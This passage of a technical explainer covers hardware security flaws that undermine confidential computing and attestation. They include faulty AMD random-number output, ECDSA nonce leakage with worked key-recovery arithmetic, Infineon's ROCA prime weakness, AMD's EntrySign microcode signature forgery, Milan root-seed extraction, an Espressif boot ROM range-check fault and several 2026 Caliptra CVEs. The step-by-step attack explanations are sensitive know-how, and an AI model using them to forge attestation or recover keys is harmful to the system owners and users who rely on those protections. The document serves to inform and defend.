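| Three or more | 3.8% | 2¹⁶⁶ or fewer |
| Seven or eight | 1 in 1.4 million | about 2³⁵ |

An attacker with a single target would almost certainly fail, but one who can test many keys only needs to find the weakest. Among ten million such keys, about seven would have at most one non-zero word, and an ordinary computer could find each of them by trying about 34 billion candidates. The average barely reflects those seven keys, which is why cryptographers prefer min-entropy.

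The figure of 26.6 bits also assumes that the words were independent. Price triggered the fault with heavy memory load, and AMD's description of the flaw includes a local attacker who influences the returned values, so the zeros may have come in bursts. In an extreme case, a source might work perfectly 90% of the time and return only zeros for the rest. The overall rate of zeros would still be 10%, but nearly one key in ten would consist entirely of zeros, and the min-entropy of the whole key would be about 3.3 bits. Neither Price nor AMD has published the pattern of zeros.

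### Mixing several sources

An operating system can protect programs from one bad source of random numbers by mixing several. Linux hashes the processor's random numbers together with other inputs, such as the timing of hardware events, and programs ask the kernel for the output. An attacker has to predict all the inputs to predict the result. Donenfeld (2024) notes in *x86/coco* that an additional input of any quality can improve the generator but cannot make it worse.

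In his reply to Price, Donenfeld worked out what would happen if Linux had no entropy source except RDSEED. The kernel draws 768 bits from it before the first program receives a random number. If a tenth of that were lost, about 688 bits would remain, and 256 are enough. The 688 figure is an average, like the entropy in the example above. Again assuming independent 32-bit words, the min-entropy would be about 80 bits, so an attacker's best single guess would still have a negligible chance of being right.

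The question soon became moot for most machines. Borislav Petkov of AMD said in the discussion of Price's second patch that, as far as he knew, the fault affected only the 16-bit and 32-bit forms of RDSEED. Donenfeld concluded that it had no effect on the generator in 64-bit Linux. That doesn't protect programs that bypass the kernel. Donenfeld understood from Qt's source code that its system generator tries RDSEED first, then RDRAND, then the kernel, but another participant reported that the Qt build in question used the unaffected 64-bit form.

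Donenfeld also asked whether RDRAND was affected, since the same noise source seeds it. A partly zero seed would be very hard to detect, because RDRAND's algorithm would still turn it into output that looks random. Petkov replied that RDRAND was not affected, again as far as he knew.

Mixing offers much less protection in confidential computing, because the host can observe or alter nearly everything that a confidential virtual machine receives, including the timing of its devices. In a 2024 change to Linux, Donenfeld therefore treated RDRAND as the only source left that such a machine can trust, and called a broken RDRAND "catastrophic" in that setting. The change makes the virtual machine draw 256 bits from RDRAND when it starts and halt if the instruction reports a failure. This check would not catch a fault like the one in Zen 5's RDSEED, in which the processor reports success.

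### How one bad number exposes a signing key

Bad random numbers can also expose a key that was sound when the chip generated it. AMD's and Intel's server processors sign their attestation reports with the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA), which needs a new random number for every signature. Cryptographers also call this number a nonce, but unlike the nonce a verifier sends, it must stay secret.

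Pornin (2013) describes the calculation in *Deterministic Usage of the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA)*. The signer has a secret key *x*. The public values are a prime number *q*, a point *G* on the curve, and the signer's public key, which is the point *xG*. The signer signs a message whose hash is *h* as follows.

1. Pick a random nonce *k* between 1 and *q* − 1.
2. Compute the point *kG* and take its horizontal coordinate, reduced modulo *q*, as *r*.
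3. Compute *s* = (*h* + *xr*) / *k* mod *q*.

The signature is the pair (*r*, *s*). An observer who knows the message can compute *h*, which leaves one equation with two unknowns, *x* and *k*. If the observer also learns *k*, the same equation gives the secret key:

*x* = (*sk* − *h*) / *r* mod *q*

An attacker can check a guess at *k* by computing *kG* and comparing its coordinate with *r*. If the signer's random source can produce only a few billion different nonces, the attacker can try them all against a single signature.

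Using the same nonce twice is just as damaging, even if the attacker has no idea what it was. Both signatures then have the same *r*, and subtracting one equation from the other removes *x*:

*k* = (*h*₁ − *h*₂) / (*s*₁ − *s*₂) mod *q*

For example, let *q* = 101, *x* = 12, *k* = 7 and *r* = 8. Two messages with hashes 15 and 50 then get the values *s*₁ = 88 and *s*₂ = 93. From these public numbers the attacker computes *k* = (15 − 50) / (88 − 93) = 7. The secret key *x* is then (88 × 7 − 15) / 8, or 601 / 8. Since 601 leaves a remainder of 96 when divided by 101, the result is 96 / 8 = 12.

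A single bad nonce can therefore let an attacker forge attestation reports with a key that has worked properly for years. Comparing signatures can reveal a repeated nonce, because *r* repeats too, but it can't reveal a nonce that is merely guessable.

An attacker can compute the key without knowing a whole nonce. Trail of Bits' *ECDSA* (2020) cites the LadderLeak attack, which recovers a key from less than one bit of information about each nonce. *Minerva*, from the CRoCS cryptography group at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, describes smart cards and software that leaked only the length of each nonce, which was enough to compute the key from a few hundred to a few thousand signatures. By comparison, if a signer built its nonces from the faulty words in the AES example, one signature in ten would use a nonce starting with 32 zero bits. TEE.fail obtained nonces by recording memory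 traffic, without any fault in the random source.

Pornin proposes computing the nonce from the secret key and the message with HMAC, so that signing needs no random numbers. Different messages get unrelated nonces, and verifiers can check the signatures without knowing how the signer chose them. The secret key itself must still come from a good random source. Pornin also warns that automatic tests cannot reliably detect a weak source, so developers often discover the flaw only after an attack.

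### Infineon's predictable primes

Keys can be weak even with a perfect random source if the software that turns random numbers into keys is flawed. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys et al., 2017) showed that this had happened in chips from Infineon, one of the three largest makers of security chips. The flaw, called ROCA, was in Infineon's software for generating RSA keys.

RSA is an older scheme for signatures and encryption. Its secret key consists of two large prime numbers, and its public key contains their product, *N*. Anyone who can split *N* into the two primes has the secret key. Software usually finds a prime by testing random numbers until one turns out to be prime, but this is slow on a small chip. Infineon's library, probably to save time, constructed each prime *p* from a formula:

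*p* = *uM* + (65537ᵃ mod *M*)

*M* is a fixed number, the product of the first 39 to 225 primes, depending on the key length. Only *u* and *a* were random, and *M* was almost as long as *p*, which left little room for them. Each prime in a 512-bit key should have had 256 random bits, but it had only 99, with 37 from *u* and 62 from *a*.

That is still too many to search one by one. For the common 2048-bit key, the same count gives about 309 bits of entropy per prime, more than the 256 bits of a strong AES key. That entropy did not protect the keys, because the attack uses the formula, so it does not have to guess every bit.

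The attack relies on Coppersmith's algorithm, which can find a prime factor of *N* from roughly half of the information in it. Nemec and colleagues noticed that the formula still holds for a smaller number, *M*′, made by multiplying only some of the primes in *M*. *M*′ has far fewer possible remainders than *M* but is still large enough for Coppersmith's algorithm to find the prime. For a 2048-bit key, the attacker needs to try at most about 2³⁴ remainders, each taking a fifth of a second, and can divide the work among many computers.

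| RSA key length | Longest time on one processor core | Cost on rented computers |
|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 1.9 hours | $0.06 |
| 1024 bits | 97 days | $76 |
| 2048 bits | 141 years | $40,305 |
| 3072 bits | 2.8 × 10²⁵ years | out of reach |
| 4096 bits | 1.3 billion years | out of reach |

The expected time and cost are half these figures. Nemec and colleagues broke several randomly chosen 512-bit and 1024-bit keys. For 2048 bits, they generated 137,000 keys on an affected card and attacked the 24 they knew would be easiest, so the figures for a typical 2048-bit key are extrapolations.

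### Five years without a symptom

Nemec and colleagues estimated that the flaw affected at least tens of millions of devices. CRoCS's public notice, *ROCA* (2017), gives about 760,000 confirmed weak keys and says the true number could be 100 to 1,000 times higher. In a random sample of about 130,000 Estonian citizens, 55% had identity cards with weak keys.

Ten of the 41 laptop models the researchers examined had an affected Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that attests to what software a computer has started. A TPM's manufacturer gives it a permanent key that proves the chip is genuine. An attacker who computes this key from its public half can, without physical access to the chip, use it to vouch for a new key made on another computer, and remote systems will accept the new key as belonging to the TPM.

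The flawed code dated from 2012 or earlier, and the researchers found the problem in January 2017. By then, the chips had passed certification under two major security standards. Normal use did not reveal the flaw because the formula did produce primes, so signatures verified and encrypted messages decrypted correctly. So many primes were still possible that two chips would practically never produce the same one. Tests of the random number generator would not have revealed the flaw either, since the generator worked correctly. ROCA weakened every RSA key that the library generated, whereas the Zen 5 fault would have left most keys strong.

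The researchers found the flaw by analysing a large number of keys from smart cards. When they divided the secret primes by small primes, some remainders occurred more often than they should have. They worked out the formula from this pattern without seeing Infineon's code. The public keys also contain a trace of the pattern, so a program can now recognise an affected key in microseconds. Anyone who knew the pattern could have run the same test on a collection of public keys years earlier.

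The group informed Infineon in February 2017 and the public in October. Estonia blocked the affected cards on 3 November and began issuing new certificates, according to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017). State officials said they had no evidence of identity theft, but forged signatures would have looked the same as genuine ones.

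## Signature checks that accept unauthorised code: AMD microcode and Espressif chips

ROCA weakened the keys, but a chip can also accept unauthorised code when the manufacturer's signing key is strong and secret. Before running signed code, the chip must check that the supplied public key belongs to the manufacturer, that the signature matches both the key and the file, and that the signed file is the one the processor will execute. Unauthorised code can pass all three checks if one of them proves less than its designers assumed. AMD made such a mistake in the check on its processors' microcode.

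### A fingerprint that others could match

Google's security researchers reported the flaw, which they called EntrySign (CVE-2024-56161), to AMD on 25 September 2024. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2025) explains how the check worked. Each microcode update carries a 2,048-bit RSA public key and a signature. The processor holds only a 128-bit fingerprint of AMD's key, written into the chip at the factory. It computes the fingerprint of the update's key, and if the two fingerprints match, it accepts that key as AMD's and uses it to check the signature.

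This is safe only with a collision-resistant hash function, for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output. With a good 128-bit hash, an attacker would need about 2¹²⁸ attempts to match AMD's fingerprint. AMD instead used AES-CMAC, a message authentication code. Two parties who share a secret key use such a code to compute a short tag for each message, which lets them detect changes made by an outsider. The code does not have to resist someone who knows the key.

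CMAC splits a message into blocks *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on, and encrypts them in a chain. Leaving out an adjustment to the last block, the calculation for two blocks is:

*c*₁ = E(*m*₁)

tag = E(*c*₁ ⊕ *m*₂)

E is encryption with the key, and ⊕ is bitwise XOR. Anyone who knows the key can compute *c*₁ for a new first block and then choose the second block so that the tag stays the same.

A toy version with two-digit numbers shows how little work this takes. Let E(*x*) be the last two digits of 7*x* + 3, where 7 and 3 are the key, and use ordinary addition in place of ⊕. For the message (12, 40), E(12) is 87. Adding 40 gives 127, whose last two digits are 27, and E(27) is 92, which is the tag. A forger who wants the message to start with 55 computes E(55) = 88, then chooses 39 as the second block because 88 + 39 is also 127. The message (55, 39) therefore has the same tag, and finding it requires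 no trial and error.

Solar Designer's *Re* (2025), a post on the oss-security mailing list, quotes Google's account of the AMD case. All processors that accept the same update need the same CMAC key, so extracting the key from one chip exposes the rest. The Google team extracted the key from an old Zen 1 processor and recognised it from an example in NIST's CMAC standard. AMD had kept using that key until at least Zen 4.

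With this key, the researchers produced new public keys that had the same fingerprint as AMD's. A forged public key is useful only to someone who can find its prime factors. A genuine RSA key has just two, both very large, but a number chosen to match a fingerprint need not. Hackaday reports that the team soon found a matching key that was fairly easy to factor. AMD also used CMAC to hash the contents of each update, so the researchers could separately make a patch that shared its signature with a message AMD had signed.

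Solar Designer argued on the mailing list that the real error was choosing CMAC without understanding its properties. This was a reply to a participant who had "no words" for the use of an example key in a real product. Solar Designer said that any other fixed key would have led to the same result, since the team already had the key before recognising it. This diagnosis is better than blaming the example key, because a random key would have delayed the attack only until someone extracted it.

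The developers may have expected CMAC to behave like HMAC, the keyed hash that Caliptra uses to derive its secrets. HMAC is built on a hash function and is about as collision-resistant as that function, even if everyone knows the key. Campbell's *Re* (2025), another post in the discussion, calls using HMAC with a fixed key for signatures "extra silly" but not harmful to security, whereas it calls CMAC "abjectly unfit" for signatures.

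### What a hostile host could change

An attacker needs administrator rights on the host, outside any virtual machine, to load forged microcode. Cloud operators have these rights, and SEV-SNP is supposed to protect customers from those operators. AMD rates the flaw's severity at 7.2 out of 10 and states that it could compromise the secrecy and integrity of a confidential virtual machine.

To demonstrate the flaw, the researchers published a patch that made RDRAND, the processor's random number instruction, always return 4. According to Google's notes, which Solar Designer quotes, the patch also set a flag to indicate that the call had failed, so that it could not harm software that checks the flag. A real attacker would have no reason to include this precaution, and a confidential virtual machine that relied on RDRAND would then generate keys the operator could predict, including its side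 of the key exchange with the GPU.

The CPU flaw also matters for accelerators. According to Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, the reference design that Nvidia published in March 2026 combines CPU TEEs with confidential GPUs and keeps model weights encrypted until attestation succeeds. The H100's verifier runs inside the confidential virtual machine, so a "pass" from it is meaningless if the operator has altered the CPU instructions it uses.

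Google first demonstrated the flaw on Zen 1 to Zen 4, and AMD added Zen 5 to its bulletin on 7 April 2025, two months after the announcement. The bulletin lists these server processors:

| EPYC series | Design | SEV-SNP | AMD's fix | Lowest safe SNP version in the attestation report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7001 "Naples" | Zen 1 | no | 13 December 2024 | – |
| 7002 "Rome" | Zen 2 | no | 13 December 2024 | – |
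| 7003 "Milan" | Zen 3 | yes | 13 December 2024 | 24 |
| 9004 "Genoa" | Zen 4 | yes | 16 December 2024 | 23 |
| 9005 "Turin" | Zen 5 | yes | planned for April 2025 | not listed |

AMD supplied the fix to computer manufacturers on these dates, and they then had to build it into updates for their own machines. The flaw also affects computers that don't use confidential computing. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-7033, March 2025* (2025) describes those effects under a second identifier, CVE-2024-36347. They include loss of control over how the processor executes instructions.

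### Why new microcode was not enough

AMD's new microcode replaces CMAC with a secure hash function in the routine that checks updates. But the faulty routine is in the processor's ROM, and a microcode update lasts only until the power goes off. After every restart, the processor would begin with the faulty routine, and a hostile operator could load forged microcode before the fix is loaded.

AMD therefore paired the microcode with an update for the AMD Secure Processor, a separate Arm core that starts before the main x86 cores. The update ensures that the new routine is in place before the x86 cores can try to load any microcode. It is part of the BIOS, the machine's start-up firmware, so an operating system cannot supply the full fix. Debian's *CVE-2024-36347* marks the flaw as one that Debian's microcode package cannot fix.

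Machines that still have the old BIOS also miss later microcode fixes. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explains that they cannot verify AMD's new signature format, so the operating system can give them nothing newer than the last compatible microcode, from October 2025. They also remain open to forged updates. In the conference talk *The Angry Path to Zen*, Kollenda describes running home-made microcode on unpatched machines for research.

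Linux 6.14 added a stopgap that loads only microcode updates whose SHA-256 hashes are on a built-in list. This helps an honest operator whose machine has been broken into, but not a customer who distrusts the operator, because the operator can install a different kernel.

### How a verifier recognises a patched machine

Forged microcode could make the x86 cores report any version number, so a remote customer needs evidence of the repair from another source. SEV-SNP's attestation reports come from the Secure Processor and include the version numbers of that processor's firmware and of the microcode. The key that signs the reports depends on those numbers.

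Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe how the processor derives this key on Milan. Each chip has a secret root seed in its fuses, and the boot ROM hashes it repeatedly:

*T*₂₅₅ = root seed

*T*ᵢ₋₁ = H(*T*ᵢ)

Firmware version 24 receives a secret made from *T*₂₄. Hashing *T*₂₄ again gives *T*₂₃, but nobody can reverse the hash to get *T*₂₅. Each later layer, including the microcode, has its own similar chain. An attacker who completely controls old firmware therefore cannot use it to sign a report as if it came from newer firmware.

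Some participants on the mailing list doubted that this could work. pointard's *Re* (2025) argued that old microcode should not be able to produce new-looking reports, because the key depends on the version. Bachmeyer's *Re* (2025) replied that such a key would have to be somewhere in the microcode, where anyone who decrypted the file could find it. In Shen and Qin's account, the secret comes from the fuses and the version only determines how many times the chip hashes it, which answers this objection.

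AMD raised the version number of the SEV-SNP firmware on Milan and Genoa in response to EntrySign. A customer can reject machines without the fix by requiring at least version 24 on Milan or 23 on Genoa. The customer has to raise this minimum, because a verifier that uses the old one will still accept unpatched machines.

AMD's scheme mixes a version number into the key, whereas Caliptra's mixes in a hash of the firmware itself. A version number identifies code only if AMD alone can produce code that the processor accepts under that number. Shen and Qin suggest that AMD could use firmware hashes too, but this would prevent it from issuing several releases under one version number, and newer firmware could no longer produce reports for older versions.

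### Doubts about earlier reports

The new version numbers cannot show whether an operator loaded forged microcode before a machine was patched. A report from an unpatched machine in 2024 has a valid signature from a genuine chip either way. Examining the machine later would not show it either, because microcode disappears when the power goes off. AMD's bulletin does not address whether anyone used the flaw before Google reported it. A customer who released a model or a key to an unpatched machine can replace the key but cannot find out whether the operator copied the model.

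On Milan, reports from after the repair are also in doubt, because Shen and Qin extracted the root seed from a Milan processor using software alone. With that seed they can sign reports for any firmware version, including versions AMD has not released, so they could produce a report that passes the check for version 24.

Their attack starts from another signature check that accepted the wrong code. On Milan, AMD's signature covered the encrypted firmware file, but the Secure Processor runs the decrypted code, so changing the decryption key changes the code without altering any signed bytes. AMD protected the decryption key with HMAC, which can show who approved it only if the HMAC key is secret. Every Milan chip has the same HMAC key, so anyone who extracts it from one chip can forge the protection on all of them. AMD avoided this problem on Zen 1 by signing the decrypted code. Zen 4 and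 Zen 5 check a hash of the decrypted code in addition to the signature.

AMD had disclosed this flaw in 2021. It could not fix the boot ROM, and Milan cannot block the old firmware, so AMD stopped encrypting new releases and raised the version number. An attacker could still take over the old firmware but could sign only as the old version. This defence worked until Shen and Qin found a second flaw: the fuses containing the root seed were protected against reading but not against writing, which allowed them to recover the seed.

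Shen and Qin reported the attack to AMD in April 2026. AMD answered that one of its experts "doesn't believe any action is necessary", because the attack first requires the flaw from 2021. But by Shen and Qin's account, that flaw remains exploitable on every Milan processor. The attacker must also control the host and repeat the attack on each chip, because every chip has a different seed, but neither requirement would much hinder a dishonest operator or owner. Shen and Qin did not demonstrate the attack on Genoa or Turin, so a cautious verifier could accept those processors and refuse Milan.

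### Espressif's missing range check

Espressif makes microcontrollers, small chips that run connected devices such as household appliances. Its *Security Advisory Concerning ECDSA Secure Boot Issue* (AR2026-006, 24 June 2026) reports that the boot ROM in four models, the ESP32-H2, ESP32-C5, ESP32-C61 and ESP32-P4, can accept an ECDSA signature that does not belong to the firmware. The fault shows how a boot ROM can get a standard signature check wrong, but it is not evidence that AI accelerators have the same fault.

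The verifier of an ECDSA signature (*r*, *s*) uses the message's hash *h*, the public values *q* and *G*, and the signer's public key *P* = *xG* in the following steps.

1. Check that *r* and *s* both lie between 1 and *q* − 1.
2. Compute *u* = *h* / *s* mod *q* and *v* = *r* / *s* mod *q*.
3. Compute the point *uG* + *vP* and accept if its horizontal coordinate, reduced modulo *q*, equals *r*.

For a genuine signature, *u* + *vx* equals the signer's nonce *k* modulo *q*, so step 3 gives the signer's point *kG*. In the earlier example with *q* = 101 and *x* = 12, the first message had *h* = 15, *r* = 8 and *s* = 88, which gives *u* = 61 and *v* = 46. Then 61 + 46 × 12 = 613, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 101, matching the nonce.

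The range check rejects values that an honest signer never produces. If *r* is zero, *v* is also zero and the public key drops out of the calculation, so the result no longer depends on who signed. If *s* is zero, step 2 divides by zero. Some methods of division modulo *q* return zero instead of an error, which makes both *u* and *v* zero. Step 3 then produces the "point at infinity", which has no coordinates, and a program that stores the missing coordinate as zero may compare zero with zero and accept the signature. The upper limit is needed because *q* leaves a remainder of zero when divided by itself, so it can cause the same problems.

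These are the standard reasons for checking the range. Espressif says that its ROM does not sufficiently enforce the range, but not which invalid values get through. The ESP32-C5 has a second fault. Its ROM never properly switches on the circuit that does the elliptic-curve arithmetic, so the circuit stays powered down during the signature check, which can still report success.

Ordinary testing can easily miss both kinds of fault. Correctly signed firmware starts normally, and a randomly damaged signature almost never contains a zero, so a tester has to submit deliberately malformed signatures to find a missing range check.

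To exploit the flaw, an attacker must replace the firmware and its signature in the device's external flash memory, which requires physical access or a place in the supply chain. The device then runs the attacker's firmware with full privileges. Network updates are not affected, because a separate software driver checks their signatures, enforces the range and switches on the circuit correctly.

AMD could work around its faulty ROM routine because another processor starts first and can replace it. On Espressif's chips, the faulty check is in the first code that runs, and no software fix exists for the chips already made. Their users have these options:

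| Products | Remedy |
|---|---|
| New products with the ESP32-H2, C5 or P4 | Use RSA signatures for secure boot, which the ROM checks correctly |
| Existing products with those chips | Switch to RSA, if the fuses still have an unused slot for the new key's fingerprint |
| Products with the ESP32-C61 | No change of signature is possible, because the chip supports only ECDSA |
| All four models | Encrypt the flash memory, or buy versions that enclose it in the chip's package |

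Encryption and packaging make the firmware harder to replace but do not fix the signature check. Espressif plans to correct the fault in future chip versions. Until then, developers who want ECDSA secure boot on these chips must turn on two settings in Espressif's development software, one of which has "insecure" in its name.

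## The 2026 vulnerabilities in Caliptra, an open-source root of trust

Caliptra is an open-source design for a small security processor, with its own boot ROM and firmware, that acts as the root of trust inside a larger chip such as a CPU or GPU. The project aims to give manufacturers shared code for checking signatures, so that they don't each have to write their own, as AMD and Espressif did, both making mistakes. Between June and August 2026, the project disclosed at least five flaws in Caliptra. One of them lets a chip run altered firmware while its attestation reports still carry the fingerprint of the approved version.

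### Who makes Caliptra and who uses it

The Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops open designs for data-centre hardware, presented Caliptra in October 2022. Its launch statement quotes AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, though the SemiAnalysis newsletter article *Caliptra* reported that Nvidia joined after the other three. Before Caliptra, manufacturers built roots of trust with differing protections, and server designers supplemented them with separate security chips on the motherboard. Confidential computing increased the need for a common design because it requires each chip to prove its own state.

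Anyone may use the design or contribute to it. According to a presentation by the CHIPS Alliance, a committee of the four founding companies decides major technical questions by a three-quarters vote. Version 1.0 came out in February 2024 and version 2.0 in April 2025. CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced the hardware design for version 2.1 that October.

It is not publicly clear which accelerators on sale contain Caliptra, or whether any of them runs an affected version. SemiAnalysis expected Microsoft and Google to require it in the chips they buy for their data centres. ABI Research's *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* claims that cloud providers are increasingly building it in. Neither statement establishes whether a particular GPU contains it. Axiado's control chip for server boards is known to offer Caliptra 1.0, but that chip is not an accelerator,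 and the 2026 disclosures list only versions 2.0 and 2.1 as affected.

### How the chip builds its identity

The chain of secrets that ties Caliptra's keys to its firmware follows a scheme called DICE, short for Device Identifier Composition Engine. In the CHIPS Alliance's specification for the version 2.1 ROM, a cold start produces three of these secrets. Leaving out most of the fixed labels that the ROM mixes in, they are:

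*c*₁ = HMAC(factory secret, label)

*c*₂ = HMAC(*c*₁, owner's secret)

*c*₃ = HMAC(*c*₂, *P*)

The chip's factory identity comes from *c*₁. The owner's secret in *c*₂ is the random value that a buyer can write into spare fuses. *P* is the content of a register that accumulates measurements. To add a measurement, the ROM hashes the register's old content together with the new measurement, so the final value depends on every measurement and their order. The measurements include whether debugging is enabled, which keys signed the firmware, the firmware's security version number, and the hash of the first piece of updatable firmware.

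The ROM derives two key pairs from each secret, one for ECDSA and one for ML-DSA, a newer signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. It erases each layer's signing keys after using them to sign the next layer's certificates. By the time the updatable firmware starts, the factory secret and the first two layers' signing keys are no longer in working memory. The first piece of firmware then derives the keys for the main firmware, called the runtime, in a similar way.

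DICE ties each key to the measurement that the chip recorded, but it cannot ensure that the chip runs the code it measured. That depends on how the ROM handles the code between checking it and starting it.

### Firmware that changes after the check

Caliptra's ROM avoids the mistake AMD made with its microcode. It compares the manufacturer's public keys with a fingerprint in the fuses, as AMD's processors do, but it computes the fingerprint with SHA-384, a collision-resistant hash function. It then checks signatures from both the manufacturer and the owner. These signatures cover a short header containing the hash of a table, and the table contains the hash of each piece of firmware. If all the hashes match, the whole file is authentic.

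NVD's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes how an attacker can bypass these checks. The flaw is in the update reset routine, which replaces the runtime without a cold restart. It also involves a second controller, the MCU, which runs the chip manufacturer's firmware. Caliptra has worked with an MCU since version 2.0, in what the project calls subsystem mode. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK*, the MCU's start-up code passes fuse settings to Caliptra and prepares the interface through which firmware arrives. Caliptra in turn loads the MCU's firmware.

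During an update reset, the new firmware sits in a staging area outside Caliptra. The chip's configuration sets the address of this area, but the ROM also accepts an address supplied with the update and does not compare the two. An attacker could exploit this missing check.

1. An attacker who controls the MCU places approved firmware in memory that the MCU can write to, and gives the ROM that address.
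2. The ROM reads the file, finds every signature and hash correct, and records the fingerprint.
3. The MCU overwrites part of the file.
4. The ROM reads the memory again and loads the altered file into Caliptra's program memory.
5. Caliptra runs the altered firmware, and its attestation reports contain the fingerprint from step 2.

Nvidia's GPUs guard against the same attack by copying firmware out of unprotected memory before checking it. Earlier versions of Caliptra may have been safe for a similar reason. Caliptra receives data through an internal memory called the mailbox, which shrank to 16 KiB in subsystem mode in version 2.1, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases*. Firmware too large for the mailbox has to be stored elsewhere. This would explain why the flaw affects version 2.1 but not 2.0, although NVD does not give a reason.

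The attack also undermines DICE. The runtime's keys depend on the recorded fingerprint, so the altered runtime presumably gets the same keys as the approved one. It could then sign false statements about the rest of the chip, and a verifier would find nothing wrong with the signature, certificates or measurements.

### How serious the flaw is, and what owners can do

The attacker must already have compromised the MCU's firmware, and the MCU must be able to write to unprotected memory that Caliptra can read. The flaw has only a medium severity score, mainly because of these conditions. NVD shows the project's own score of 5.6 out of 10 and has not yet made its own assessment. OSV's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026), from a database of open-source software flaws, gives 5.7 for the same underlying ratings.

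Those ratings assign a high impact to the integrity of Caliptra itself and no impact to any other system. The lack of impact on other systems is hard to accept for a root of trust, because other systems use its reports to determine whether to release secrets. The scoring scheme also has no field for whether a failure is visible, so a flaw scores no higher if it goes unnoticed.

The flaw affects ROM versions 2.1.0 and 2.1.1. Chips that already contain this ROM will keep the fault. Neither database lists a workaround, but the conditions for the attack suggest some partial ones:

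- A manufacturer may be able to use the chip's settings to stop the MCU from writing to memory that Caliptra can read.
- Well-maintained MCU firmware makes the first step of the attack harder.
- A cold restart makes the ROM load and check the firmware afresh through a different routine, which should remove altered code. An attacker who still controls the MCU could then repeat the attack.

New chips can carry a corrected ROM, but the databases don't make clear which version is corrected. OSV lists 2.1.1 as both the last affected version and the fixed one. The written description, identical in both databases, includes 2.1.1 among the affected versions, so a careful buyer would ask for a version later than 2.1.1.

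The project may have caught this flaw early. The affected builds in OSV's list date from 7 February to 19 March 2026, and the disclosure followed in early August. Chips usually take a year or more to get from a finished design to customers, so probably few, if any, accelerators with this ROM were in use by then. Manufacturers about to send a design to the factory would have had time to replace the ROM.

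### Unchecked firmware on the second controller

Another of the 2026 flaws could help an attacker meet the condition that the MCU is already compromised. OSV's *CVE-2026-5818* (2026) describes a fault in "hitless" updates, which replace the MCU's firmware without interrupting the machine. Caliptra's runtime is supposed to verify the new firmware first, but it checks a function's return value incorrectly, so the firmware can bypass verification. This flaw has the highest score of the five, at 7.2, and affects runtime versions 2.0.0, 2.0.1 and 2.1.0.

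A chip with runtime 2.1.0 and ROM 2.1.0 would have both flaws. An attacker might install malicious MCU firmware through the faulty update and use it to alter Caliptra's own firmware. This combined attack is only a possibility, since OSV does not link the two flaws, and the attacker would need extensive privileges on the machine to begin it. Manufacturers can prevent it by updating the runtime, which can be replaced, unlike the ROM.

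An update only helps if the chip rejects the old version. The ROM checks this using the firmware's security version number, which the CHIPS Alliance says it raises when a serious flaw requires it. The alliance's release table lists the number as zero for every version from 1.0 to 2.1. If the repaired runtime keeps that number, a chip will still accept the flawed runtime, unless the manufacturer assigns a higher number when signing the firmware. A verifier would also accept the old runtime until someone removed its fingerprint from the approved list.

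### An authentication tag that skips the beginning

Caliptra 2.0 and later also encrypt data for other parts of the chip. OSV's *CVE-2026-6458* (2026) describes a fault in how Caliptra's runtime firmware uses the AES-GCM cipher to do this. The same cipher protects traffic between a CPU and an Nvidia GPU, but the fault is not in the cipher itself, and nothing suggests that Nvidia's encryption hardware shares it.

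AES-GCM encrypts a message in blocks of 128 bits and then computes an authentication tag from the encrypted blocks *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on. It starts with *X*₀ = 0 and works through the blocks in order:

*X*ᵢ = (*X*ᵢ₋₁ ⊕ *C*ᵢ) · *H*

*H* is a secret number derived from the key, ⊕ is bitwise XOR, and the dot stands for a special multiplication that always gives a 128-bit result. A last block, *L*, contains the message's length. The sender gets the tag by XORing the final *X* with a secret mask that is different for every message. The sender can also include associated data, such as an address, which the tag protects but which stays readable. This data goes through the same calculation before the encrypted blocks.

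For a message of three blocks without associated data, the last step gives:

*X*₄ = *C*₁·*H*⁴ ⊕ *C*₂·*H*³ ⊕ *C*₃·*H*² ⊕ *L*·*H*

Each encrypted block appears in this sum, so changing any one of them changes the result.

Programs can pass a long message to Caliptra in several batches. Between batches, the firmware has to save the current value of *X* and restore it later. The affected firmware fails to save *X* after the first batch if the message has no associated data. If the first batch consisted of *C*₁ and *C*₂, the calculation continues as though they had never been there:

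*X*₄ = *C*₃·*H*² ⊕ *L*·*H*

A toy version shows the effect. It replaces ⊕ with ordinary addition, keeps only the remainder after division by 101, and uses *H* = 5 and a mask of 20. The three encrypted blocks are 10, 20 and 30, the length is 3, and the first batch contains the first two blocks.

| Step | Correct firmware | Affected firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Block 10 | (0 + 10) × 5 = 50 | 50 |
| Block 20 | (50 + 20) × 5 → 47 | 47, then lost |
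| Block 30 | (47 + 30) × 5 → 82 | (0 + 30) × 5 → 49 |
| Length 3 | (82 + 3) × 5 → 21 | (49 + 3) × 5 → 58 |
| Tag | 21 + 20 = 41 | 58 + 20 = 78 |

If an attacker changes the first block from 10 to 99, the correct tag changes from 41 to 15. The affected firmware still produces 78, so the tag doesn't reveal the change.

An attacker can make a useful change to the message without the key. AES-GCM encrypts by XORing the message with a stream of secret bits, so flipping one bit of the encrypted text flips the same bit of the decrypted message. An attacker who knows that the message begins with a particular setting can change it to another setting of the same length, but still cannot read anything they did not already know. The project accordingly rated the vulnerability 5.1, with no loss of secrecy and a low impact on integrity.

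### When anyone would notice the wrong tag

Whether anyone notices this failure depends on what checks the tag. A program that follows the standard computes 41 where the affected chip sent 78, and rejects the message. This would happen with practically every message of this kind, even without an attacker, so developers connecting an affected chip to other equipment would soon notice that the two could not communicate.

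Two affected chips may compute the same wrong tag. OSV describes the fault for encryption, but if decryption uses the same faulty step, the receiving chip also drops the first batch and computes 78, provided both chips divide the message in the same way. If the receiver's first batch contained only one block, it would drop less than the sender did, and the tags would not match.

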